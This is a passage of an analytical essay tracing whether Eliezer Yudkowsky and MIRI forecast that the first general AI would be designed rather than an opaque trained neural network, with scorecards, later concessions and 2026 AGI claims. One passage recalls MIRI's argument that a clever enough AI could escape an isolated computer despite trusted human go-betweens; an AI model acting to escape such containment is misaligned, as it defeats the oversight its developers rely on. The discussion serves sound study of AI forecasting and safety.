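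The basement scenario also looks much like the institute's own plan. Yudkowsky said that the institute intended to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When someone asked whether the team would release nothing until it was ready to take over the world, he replied that they "were not planning to have any windows in the basement" (p. 469). The audience laughed at both remarks, but he also said in earnest that he hoped to build an AI quite unlike a human, because it would work better (p. 471). He called the brain "a completely crap design" (p. 470), citing a puzzle in which most people fail to choose the right cards to test a simple rule. People tend to picture their own plans succeeding, so the scenario may reflect the institute's ambitions more than its view of everyone else's chances.

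### How much hardware a mind needs

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought a mind roughly as capable as a human's would need less computing power than that. In a comment in December 2008, he wrote that he suspected people could build one on an ordinary desktop computer of that year, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (p. 257). He called this "just a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

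His reasons were that he no longer thought evolution had designed the brain especially cleverly, and that he thought slow neurons must force it into wasteful methods. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the brain has time for fewer than a hundred steps in a row when it must respond at once. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. A processor running at two billion cycles a second can take twenty million steps for each step a neuron takes, and a good design could use that speed to think in long chains of steps (p. 266).

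His claim is about the best design people might find. The first AI to work could be far worse, so a network that needs a million times as much computing power does not refute the claim. But he also drew the practical conclusion that if computers had been fast enough for years, what was missing had to be insight. He wrote that hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that nobody knew how to use it for thinking (p. 266). Anyone who believes this will expect the team with the best ideas to win, whatever its budget. When the Jane Street audience asked about governments, he said he did not think the answer was to "throw warm computers at the problem" (p. 466).

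He did think that hardware could help a program whose methods were already fairly good. He guessed that for an AI somewhere between a chess computer and a person, ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving things (p. 263). If *C* is computing power and *v* is the speed of improvement, that guess fits

*v* ∝ *C*^(1/4),

because the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. Even so, he thought the gain might be enough to set off an AI that had been improving too slowly to matter.

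Yudkowsky was more explicit in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that the institute published in 2013 and that he and Hanson reprinted. "I expect AI to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware," he wrote, but he could not rule out that "some large agency" would run its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start, and he would not call that implausible (p. 628). He plainly regarded this scenario as an exception. It describes today's AI companies fairly well, though they are businesses rather than agencies.

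His views on hardware are also hard to reconcile with his 2001 argument that computing power can make up for missing theory. If a desktop had been enough since 1996, the world already had a vast surplus of computing power in 2008, which should have been helping the people with little theory. He could have replied that blind methods such as evolution need far more power still, but he had himself made the argument for expecting opaque methods to make progress.

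### Hanson's bet on knowledge

Hanson doubted that a handful of insights would be enough to build a powerful AI. He compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because of everything people have put there over the years. Somebody could design a city with better streets and subways and build it in the desert, but hardly anyone would move there (p. 446). He thought a mind is likewise powerful mainly because it knows many useful things, and that machines would somehow have to get them from us.

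That is why Hanson supported Cyc. Douglas Lenat started the project after Eurisko, his self-improving program, stopped making progress, which he blamed on how little knowledge it contained. He decided that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a program had enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable and admired the size of Cyc's knowledge base (p. 226). He added that if having a lot of knowledge matters that much, serious AI projects ought to import what Cyc already contains.

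Yudkowsky was appalled, and said Cyc was built on the Lisp-token fallacy. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, because its moves never depended on the word "bishop". He thought Cyc might still show some grasp of the number four but would lose almost everything else it seemed to know (p. 228). Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation (p. 229). That is a fair criticism of the test, though a person who lost every word would keep the skills that don't depend on language, such as cooking.

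By 2011 Hanson admitted that Cyc would not replace humans any time soon, and said that its contents were apparently not enough. Yudkowsky answered that the theory behind Cyc had been "incrementally more and more falsified" (p. 474).

So he clearly did not expect symbolic AI to succeed, but his reasons fit somewho expected better designers to build another kind of AI. He complained that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning, no decision theory and no way of sensing or acting (p. 229). A programmer with the right theory could set out to build each of these. He thought programs like Cyc copied the words people use but left out the hidden machinery that gives the words meaning, and that the difficulty of creating such machinery was "what stops modern-day humans from creating AI" (p. 242).

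Hanson also emphasized hardware, writing after the live debate that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497). He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power. This is much closer to how companies made the leading systems of 2026 than the basement scenario is, although he also backed emulation and typing facts in by hand, and neither method produced those systems.

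### What the institute published

The institute's own position was more cautious than the basement scenario. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they suspected AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that faster computers alone would not solve it. This is the same view of hardware, but worded with "suspect" instead of "expect". They also wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly.

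They admitted that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so they could not be confident that it would arrive in the next few decades. They then listed advantages that earlier researchers had lacked:

- progress in machine-learning algorithms,
- more research money from the technology industry,
- hardware fast enough for methods that need a lot of computation,
- enormous datasets,
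- findings from neuroscience.

The first four advantages closely match what went into the neural networks that followed. The list is part of an argument that AI might come sooner than people thought, and the institute did not say that these advantages favoured an opaque system over a designed one. But the next decade would have surprised a reader of this paper less than a reader who knew only about the basement scenario.

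For safety, Yudkowsky and colleagues still preferred an AI that people had designed with care. They hoped researchers could guarantee what an AI was trying to do even after it had rewritten itself, because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable. They imagined an AI that makes a million changes to its code, one after another. For a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, the risk at each change could be only about one in a hundred million (0.99 ≈ (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000). Nobody could reach that by testing alone, so they wanted proofs.

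Yet they also wrote that "one route to safe AI may start with human brain emulation". Neuroscientists would copy individual people whose motivations were already known. Nobody would have designed the resulting mind or be able to read it, but people would trust it because they had trusted the original. They seem to have thought that an opaque system might be safe enough as a starting point if it was familiar. This is an exception to the requirement that safe AI be designed. Yudkowsky had allowed no exceptions two years earlier, when he wrote that strong insight was the only way he could see to make AI safe.

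The institute's stated plan had also changed. In 2006 it had asked on its website for money to create a self-improving AI. By 2010 it described its work as research, education and conferences, and said it aimed to "seed" research programs that it was too small to carry out alone. Yudkowsky's remarks about the basement a year later suggest that he had not given up on building the AI himself. The institute's papers are not an independent check on his views, since he was the lead author of the 2010 paper and wrote the 2013 report.

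### How much confidence he had

Under one of Yudkowsky's posts on failed predictions, Hanson wrote that you need a probability for each item and a rival forecast for comparison to score a forecast properly (p. 224). In this case we have the rival forecast but no probability. Yudkowsky had said at the start of the debate that he trusted himself to draw only "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only where the evidence was lopsided (p. 20). He drew one about the speed of takeoff, but never one about designed AI coming before trained networks.

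"We tend to visualize" is a weak phrase, and the basement scenario combines several claims. Suppose somebody gives a 70 per cent chance that people will write the first AI from insights into intelligence, a 50 per cent chance that a small team will do it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that an explosion will follow. The whole scenario then has a 21 per cent chance, although it may still be the first one that person visualizes. A critic who treats the scenario as a firm prediction is therefore claiming too much, but a person can doubt it and still think a designed AI quite likely.

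Yudkowsky used stronger words when he told the Jane Street audience, "I expect the dawn of artificial intelligence to look like" somebody building the first AI of its kind, a prototype from a research project that draws on published insights (p. 458). Together with his preference for hand-coding over emulation and his view of hardware, this amounts to a prediction that people would more likely than not build the first AI out of ideas about how intelligence works, with computing power a secondary matter. He was unsure enough to allow that a large agency with a lot of hardware might build it.

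He was much less committed to the view that those people would understand the result. In December 2008 he expected that by default they would not, and that they would fully understand it only on the one path that led to a Friendly AI. In these years, therefore, we find the forecast that the first general AI would be designed, but not that it would also be understood.

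## 2014 to 2026: what Yudkowsky and his institute said after neural networks succeeded

*Deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. In 2008 Yudkowsky would not concede that the most advanced neural networks would think, even on a computer as fast as the brain. By 2023 he expected companies to produce something smarter than humanity by making such networks bigger. One critic searched his published writing and asked other readers for help, but could not establish when, how or why he had changed his mind.

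Yudkowsky's later statements show what he came to believe he had expected. We have to check his claims of foresight against the older texts, but he has little reason to exaggerate when he admits a mistake or credits someone else.

### A Facebook conversation, remembered and corrected

The most specific testimony about the mid-2010s came from a LessWrong user who remembered a Facebook group discussion from some time between 2014 and 2017. According to the user, Yudkowsky said the success of deep learning was evidence that should shift people's opinions, but he still did not think neural networks were "the royal road to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The user thought Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI, but remembered this less clearly.

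By 2025, people were telling the story with more certainty. A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, wrote that Yudkowsky had expected symbolic AI, not deep learning, to lead to AGI. The date also varied, with one comment giving 2015 or 2016 and another giving around 2017.

The same person almost certainly wrote both recollections. Both include the Facebook group, the phrase "royal road" and the complaint that Yudkowsky never explained his change of mind. The LessWrong commenter's account is deactivated. In a June 2026 addition to *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard 2023), a running thread of short posts, the EA Forum commenter mentioned having a LessWrong account that had been inactive for years. So this is one person's memory told several times, and it became more definite each time.

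On 18 January 2026 the commenter found the old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI's staff. The commenter then added notices to the EA Forum comments, admitting to misremembering important details and asking readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. The notices are a reason to disregard the recollections as evidence, but they don't show that Yudkowsky believed the opposite, because the commenter did not specify which details were wrong.

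The part about symbolic AI was doubtful anyway. Another commenter had already called it made up, citing Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction that symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence. A third pointed out that many methods lie between hand-written symbols and deep learning, including probabilistic programs, automatic program-writing and evolution. Someone who doubted deep learning in 2016 could have been hoping for any of these.

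### AlphaGo and GPT-3

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that relied on neural networks, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. A LessWrong reader guessed that this changed Yudkowsky's mind, because they had once heard someone who worked at MIRI say that the match surprised him. Even if this second-hand story is true, he may have been surprised only that a program mastered Go so soon, which would tell us little about what kind of general AI he expected.

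In late 2021, Yudkowsky argued in writing with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress than he did. Yudkowsky claimed that events since his debate with Hanson had fit his own views better than Hanson's, and that people who shared Hanson's gradual view had seemed surprised by AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. He also claimed to have judged the importance of AGI better than most early effective altruists.

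Yudkowsky credited other people with correct, bold predictions about neural networks. He praised Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for foreseeing "that deep learning would work at all" and for saying in advance that his company could master Go. He also praised Dario Amodei for predicting that adding more layers would produce OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 "instead of just asymptoting and petering out".

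A prediction is bold only if well-informed people seriously doubt it. By praising Hassabis and Amodei in this way, Yudkowsky conceded that they had been right about the method and the role of computing power when it was hard to be right. He did not list either among his own successes, so the passage counts against a claim that he foresaw the rise of neural networks. It does not show that he forecast their failure, because he did not say that he had predicted the opposite.

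In another conversation from that year, Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, asked how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's. When Ngo asked what predictions he had made from 2008 to 2015, Yudkowsky could recall none in particular.

That answer doesn't support defenders who credit Yudkowsky with predicting the success of opaque AI, or critics who want to show that he firmly predicted its failure. It also can't replace the record of what he said earlier. In 2011 he told the Jane Street audience that he expected the first AI to come from a research project built on published insights. He may not have thought of this as a prediction, or he may have forgotten it.

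After GPT-3, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was still underestimating how far more hardware and money would take the existing methods. He considered Yudkowsky underconfident that AI spending and laboratories would keep growing, so he offered to bet on future spending and on the size of particular laboratories.

### From ten insights to "zero to two"

Yudkowsky was much clearer in his 2023 TED talk. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He described them as huge, unreadable tables of numbers that people nudge towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working". He said the companies racing to enlarge them would at some point "cough out something that's smarter than humanity". His "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

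By 2023 Yudkowsky had accepted that neural networks could lead to AI and that computing power mattered. In 2008 he wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how their algorithm would produce intelligence. In 2023 he expected companies to succeed without being able to explain this, so he had given up that claim.

The number of missing ideas had also fallen. In 2011 he guessed that a small team would need about ten more big insights. His model for those insights was Pearl's work on causality, which helps people understand how to reason, whereas the transformer helps people train a network that reasons in ways they cannot follow. The lower number is therefore poor evidence that his guess was good and that researchers found eight or ten of those insights in the next twelve years. If they had found most of them, he could hardly have told the audience that nobody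 understands the result.

His proposals from that year also imply a new view of hardware. In *Time* magazine he called for a moratorium on AI training runs. This would do little to stop a few programmers from writing a seed AI on a desktop computer, which Yudkowsky had once suspected was powerful enough for a human-level mind. MIRI's governance team has since studied how governments could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI, and how to build tamper-proof checks into the chips. These measures make sense if the dangerous projects need enormous numbers of chips, but he could support them and still believe that a better design could run on much less computing power.

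LessWrong readers disagree about how much Yudkowsky admitted in his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. One critic wrote that Yudkowsky had described his own doubts about neural networks as a wrong prediction. Another reader, arguing with the critic, asked exactly which networks Yudkowsky had said would not work. This reader thought the transcript showed him doubting deep learning, which was only one of several approaches, and that people now forget the others because deep learning won. The distinction is fair, but it does little to defend the forecast, because deep learning produced the leading systems.

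### "Wrong about the timing"

Some defend Yudkowsky by saying that he never denied neural networks could work and objected mainly to their opacity. The best-known version of this defence comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for an essay on the *scaling hypothesis* (the idea that neural networks keep becoming more capable as they get larger). Gwern thought the objection still held, and quoted Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of trained networks, as saying that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do". According to Gwern, Yudkowsky's mistake, which he has admitted, was about timing.

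The 2007 and 2008 essays only partly support the claim about Yudkowsky's main objection. The remark about timing is a bigger concession than it seems.

The forecast is about which kind of AI comes first, so it is a claim about timing. Suppose someone in 2008 expected designed AI in 2040 and general AI made from neural networks in 2080, but the neural-network AI arrives in 2030. Their forecast would have failed because the opaque system came first, even though they never denied that neural networks would work and were wrong only about the date.

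Gwern also excused the mistake on the grounds that nearly everyone made it, since neural networks could do so little in 2008. The one exception Gwern named was Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s. He based this partly on the growth of computing power, which proved a good guide, and partly on discoveries about the brain, which mattered much less than he had hoped. Gwern noted that the leading systems look nothing like a brain.

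Another reader answered that there had been more to see at the time. In a 2007 lecture at Google, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained a new way to read handwriting:

1. He stacked layers that became smaller and smaller until only a few dozen units remained, and then added layers that grew again.
2. He trained the whole network to reproduce each picture it received. The picture had to pass through the narrow middle, so the network had to find a compact description of it.
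3. He then used labelled examples to train a small, ordinary network to turn those descriptions into characters.

The first stage of training needed no labels, so Hinton could feed the network huge amounts of data. The reader remembered this as the first real leap in the technology in decades. Hindsight surely affects that memory, since plenty of promising demonstrations lead nowhere. But the lecture shows that somebody who followed the field in 2007 could have seen that neural networks were more than a thirty-year-old idea with good publicity.

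"Timing" describes Gwern's mistake better than Yudkowsky's. Gwern was interested in neural networks in 2008 because he reasoned that people are neural networks, so neural networks must be able to produce general intelligence. He still considers this argument obviously correct, and doubted only how soon neural networks would succeed. Yudkowsky had spent several essays attacking arguments that artificial neural networks should work because the brain does, and he doubted that people had good reason to expect success at all.

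### The 2025 book and Collier's objection

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. One of the book's main ideas is that people grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them.

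By the sentence test, this is a claim about safety. The opacity of neural networks is now central to the argument. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed networks that could not inspect themselves among the easier assumptions for a designer of Friendly AI, and in 2006 he discussed networks in a few sentences near the end of a long chapter.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that its argument had not changed with the technology. She wrote that the AIs in Yudkowsky's old posts were hand-coded, each with its own architecture, and that like most researchers of the time he saw little potential in deep learning. She credited him with admitting this mistake. But she argued that today's systems differ from the ones he imagined in their architecture, their training and what they require in order to improve, and that the authors still "come to the exact same conclusions they always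 have". Critics of MIRI repeated her objection in late 2025 in the comments on the institute's first fundraiser in six years.

Her account of the old technology is mostly right about the institute's own plans and the basement scenario, but it leaves out the 2004 and 2006 warnings that people could build AI without understanding it.

An unchanged conclusion is also not a fault in itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the first general AI will be designed, and puts the chance of disaster at 90 per cent if it is designed and 95 per cent if it is opaque. Their overall estimate of disaster is 91.5 per cent (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 95). If they learn that the AI will be opaque, they should raise that estimate only to 95 per cent, even though their forecast about design was wrong.

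This answer works only if 95 per cent is the right figure for the systems that people built, and Collier gave a reason to doubt that. The most capable AIs learn from text that people wrote, so they take in human values and ways of thinking. A program that a small team writes from abstract principles does not acquire these automatically. On her view, growing an AI might therefore make it safer than crafting one. If so, the fact that grown AI came first should have greatly changed Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

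A MIRI employee, speaking personally and not for Yudkowsky, called this point badly wrong and directed readers to the material for chapters 2 to 4 in the book's online supplement, which addresses it. The commenter who had remembered the Facebook discussion was not satisfied. To this critic, the entire debate seemed to depend on whether deep learning resembles human thinking, and whether it differs in a way that would kill everyone. Another critic complained that the employee was defending a weaker claim than the book's. This second critic argued that an AI might be very hard to make safe and still make a deal with humanity, or have no goals of its own and remain a tool.

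### Whether the architecture ever mattered

The same employee gave the fullest reply to the charge that the theory had changed without explanation. The employee said that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would achieve general AI, and that when he called one method unworkable or another less hopeless, he was guessing tentatively. Some of those guesses turned out wrong, but the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux". The employee argued that any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be extremely hard to make safe, because the great majority of possible systems with that much power do not care about people.

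The employee compared this with playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison explains how somebody could misjudge neural networks and still be right about the danger. But people trust the prediction about Stockfish because they have seen how it plays against humans, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The analogy does poorly on Yudkowsky's own test, which is how shocked you would have a right to be if the conclusion proved false.

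Calling Yudkowsky agnostic fits some of what he said. In 2010 someone gave him a chance to say that the machine learning of the day could not lead to general AI, and he seemed to hold back. He said that projects advertising themselves as general AI nearly all failed immediately, but added that sensible academics with a good partial solution would just call it AI. The description does not fit his 2008 sentence about what designers would have to explain, or his 2013 statement that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms", neither of which was noncommittal.

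The employee also thought that people often mistake MIRI's arguments for predictions when they were meant to show how hard the problem is. Critics once assumed that any competent laboratory would keep a dangerous AI on an isolated computer, with a few trusted people as go-betweens. MIRI replied that a clever enough AI could escape even then. Now that laboratories connect their systems to the Internet, some people say MIRI was wrong, as if it had predicted that laboratories would isolate them. The employee suggested that Yudkowsky was similarly arguing that an AI would be hard to make safe *even if* people built it from parts they thoroughly understood.

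Yudkowsky did reason this way in the 2001 tables, where he told designers to prepare for conditions he did not always expect. But nobody was pressing him to assume a designed AI in 1999, when he planned to write one, or at Jane Street, when he described how he expected AI to begin. In those texts, design was part of what he expected.

The employee replied that architecture did not matter, except that a particular one "might make reliable alignment possible at all", where *alignment* means getting an AI to want what its makers intend. That exception is important because it is the safety requirement on which the institute's old strategy depended. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought both designed and opaque AI could destroy the world, but his hope of avoiding this depended on which kind came first, because the only way he could see to a Friendly AI was through strong insight into intelligence.

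Collier's complaint that nothing in the core story has changed overlooks a complete change in the remedy. For years MIRI looked for the missing theory, partly through a programme called agent foundations, which studied mathematically how an agent should reason and pursue goals. The employee considers that programme a success, but said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had come to essentially nothing. MIRI says it shifted from technical research to warning the public around 2022. It has since drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

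The agent-foundations work did not assume neural networks, but this is weak evidence of whether the institute expected designed AI to come first. Researchers would want such a theory if they expected AI to be designed, but also if they feared it would be opaque and hoped to offer an alternative.

A programmer with decades of experience close to machine learning made the more basic criticism that MIRI was wrong in the 2010s to suppose anyone could make the inner workings of intelligence mostly readable. A small robot with a camera, for example, receives an array of numbers, and the best it can do is work out that the red thing ahead is probably an apple, less probably a drinks can and possibly a bunch of cherries. The programmer argued that between the array and those probabilities there is always a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret. The programmer also likened MIRI's papers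 to Cyc at first, but withdrew the comparison when another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had attacked Cyc for years.

If the programmer is right, people cannot build a general AI that they fully understand. Anyone who also accepts the safety requirement must then conclude that no general AI can be made reliably safe, and that a halt is the only policy left. MIRI now calls for a halt, but it claims only that general AI cannot be made reliably safe with present techniques and understanding.

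In the same fundraiser, MIRI described its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI "without catastrophic outcomes". That fairly describes the later years, but Yudkowsky founded the institute to bring AI about sooner.

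## 2022 to 2026: how the score changes with the reading

In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky wrote as if AI were almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought many people were taking this estimate on trust, so he reviewed how some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions had turned out. The following year a LessWrong user scored Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. These are the two main scorecards, and neither author set out to ask whether designed AI would come first.

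### Garfinkel's list of misses

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". He told readers that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, and estimated about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something.

He considered two of the examples fairly clear misses. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity, and in 2001 he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010. Garfinkel thought three other examples were open to dispute:

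- Yudkowsky was confident that AI would advance suddenly, in one place and without much computing power, as in the basement scenario.
- He treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, although they had important gaps.
- He relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about consistent choices and conclude that a powerful AI will pursue some goal single-mindedly.

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

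Only the 2001 date and the basement scenario concern how people would build AI. The date tests the institute's belief, on which its plan rested, that it could succeed within about ten years. The basement scenario includes the forecast, but Garfinkel mainly criticised the size of the jump. When Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought even this version needed much stronger arguments. But the size of the jump is not evidence for or against the forecast, since an opaque AI could make such a jump and a designed one could fail to.

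Garfinkel came closest to scoring the forecast when he explained where the scenario came from. He thought Yudkowsky expected people to improve AI by coding rather than training, using little hardware, because AI research in 2008 was closer to ordinary programming. If so, Yudkowsky adopted the forecast from the field around him instead of comparing methods, and his mistake would be a common one.

One commenter compared the two oldest examples to someone's high-school essays, and noted that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 date "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". That caveat makes the miss less serious. The commenter also thought the range of 2005 to 2020 looked more like a 70 per cent interval than a 90 per cent one. Garfinkel replied that a belief someone founds an organisation on is more revealing than a casual opinion.

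The commenter also found an admission of the kind Garfinkel had looked for. In a later dialogue, Yudkowsky wrote about "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who in 1999 had put the most realistic date for a seed AI at 2020. He called his younger self "plainly and simply wrong", and added that almost nobody attached probability distributions to forecasts at the time. He clearly enough admitted being wrong about the date, but he did not mention having expected the wrong kind of AI.

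Ngo objected to the method itself. He argued that people who do original work will always have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should rely on him to decide which ideas to take seriously, not to settle exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still give unreliable estimates.

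The 2006 warning about opaque techniques was worth taking seriously, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for it by Ngo's standard. Whether designed AI would come first is a question about likelihood, so Garfinkel's standard is the right one for judging that forecast.

After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and formed the impression that Yudkowsky had been guided by some dramatic, overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he could not show that they were representative, so he dropped that claim and labelled them cherry-picked. A commenter pointed out that both clear misses came from the same early stage.

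Garfinkel did not count the predictions he left out, so his list can show that someone made serious mistakes but not how often. Five misses would be a terrible record out of six predictions and a good one out of fifty.

### A score against Hanson

The LessWrong reviewer tried to avoid cherry-picking by using only the published volume of the Hanson debate. The reviewer mostly kept predictions that the speakers had made more than once, and only those on which the next fifteen years had brought strong evidence. For each subject, the reviewer asked whether what happened would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Yudkowsky or to someone who had believed Hanson.

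The standard measure of surprise at an event is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the person gave it beforehand. A person who gave it 60 per cent has a surprise of 0.51, and a person who gave it 20 per cent has a surprise of 1.61. The reviewer had no such probabilities and had to estimate the surprise informally.

| Subject | Who did better, according to the reviewer | Connection with the four claims |
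|---|---|---|
| Whether Cyc was promising | Yudkowsky, clearly | It concerns symbolic AI, which is only one kind of designed AI |
| Whether hand-coded AI would arrive before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | The forecast, depending on what "hand-coded" means |
| Whether AIs could easily share what they had learned | Hanson | None directly |
| Whether an improvement to one AI would help others | Hanson | None directly |
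| Whether algorithms mattered much more than computing power | Hanson | Indirect evidence on the forecast and the understanding claim |
| Whether AI would need the knowledge people had accumulated | Unclear | None directly |
| Whether a few big insights would be enough | Hanson on one reading, Yudkowsky on another | Indirect evidence on the forecast |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but could imagine a fair judge calling it a draw or a large win for Hanson.

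Only the row about emulation compares two ways of building the first AI. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky the point because the reviewer's definition of "hand-coded" AI included machine-learning algorithms that people had programmed. Trained networks do not count as designed AI, so a reader who cares only about the forecast would remove the point from Yudkowsky's score.

Readers argued most about computing power. One asked what would have happened if someone had sent either modern AI chips or the following decade's research papers back to 2008. The reader thought the papers alone would have taken people a long way, and concluded that the main shortage had been ideas. That may be right, but it doesn't make the forecast correct, because most of those papers explain how to train networks, not how the trained networks think.

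Another reader noted that a modern language model can run on a laptop once trained, which partly supports Yudkowsky's belief that thinking needs little hardware. The reviewer replied that models small enough for a laptop were much less capable than the best ones, and that a laptop could not train them. Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind running on a desktop computer from 2008 or earlier.

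Yudkowsky later gave Ngo a different explanation. He said the reliance on enormous computing power came from the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than from a basic fact about computer science. Perhaps cleverer people could have written an AI for a small computer, but a forecast of what people will build first has to account for how clever they are, so his explanation doesn't excuse the forecast's error.

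He also told Ngo that in the debate he had argued that complex architectures should generalise across many subjects, and that GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than he had argued. He remembered pointing out to Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that remark. It may have appeared elsewhere, but it shouldn't count towards the score until someone finds it.

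Hanson did not foresee trained networks either, so comparing Yudkowsky with him shows little about how well Yudkowsky did on this question, whichever items are scored. Moravec would be harder to beat, because he tied progress in AI to the growth of computing power. His 1988 book *Mind Children* has a section on reaching human equivalence in forty years, which would be 2028. LessWrong readers disagree about whether he meant this as a date for general AI, but someone who believed him would probably have found the 2020s less surprising than someone who believed Yudkowsky or Hanson.

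Several readers also disputed the verdicts. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing what AIs have learned, since companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Another argued that if people still disagree about who was right after the events have happened, the original statements may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

### Whether the forecast has failed yet

The forecast concerns the first general AI, so nobody can score it for certain until people agree that one exists. They came closest to agreeing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a trained model. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

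The strongest evidence for them came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserves its internal reasoning between steps. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

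ARC Prize still did not call Astra a general AI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the organization as "not claiming that it is AGI" and its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

There is no accepted test to settle the matter. AGI Society lists proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In a more recent one, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

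Earlier in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that no set of benchmark scores is enough to show general intelligence. They understand general intelligence as flexible competence in new situations, and accuse people who claim it has been achieved of weakening the definition.

The literal forecast is therefore still open. If Astra is a general AI, the forecast has failed, because Astra is an opaque system. If it isn't, a designed AI could still be first, but it would have to overtake the trained networks that already lead the field. If a designed AI were about to arrive, we would expect at least one such project to be close to the lead by now, and none is. The evidence is therefore strongly against the forecast, even without agreement on what counts as a general AI.

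A fair rule for deciding whether an AI counts as designed would be fixed in advance and specify how much its makers must understand. One possible rule counts an AI as designed only if its makers can explain what the parts that determine its behaviour do.

Astra's behaviour on the test shows why the rule has to be that specific. ARC Prize reported that Astra turned the unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. No programmer wrote these rules, and the network that produced them is as opaque as before, although the result looks a little like symbolic AI and a person may be able to read some of the rules. This is evidence that trained systems can produce readable models of a small world, but not that anybody designed those systems.

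Trained systems might also design a different kind of AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models now do part of its AI research. Suppose a later model worked out how intelligence works and designed a successor that people could check part by part. If the later model was already a general AI, the forecast would still be false, because an opaque system would have come first. If only the successor was general, the first general AI would be a designed one, but its designer would be an AI rather than a human programmer. Yudkowsky's forecast was about programmers, so he would deserve at most partial credit.

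Such a successor would better fit his nightmare scenario of December 2008, in which a mind built from half-understood tricks gains insight into intelligence. People would also have to check for themselves that the successor was transparent, because if they relied on its opaque designer's explanation, they would be trusting the kind of system they had hoped to replace.

### What the score would be

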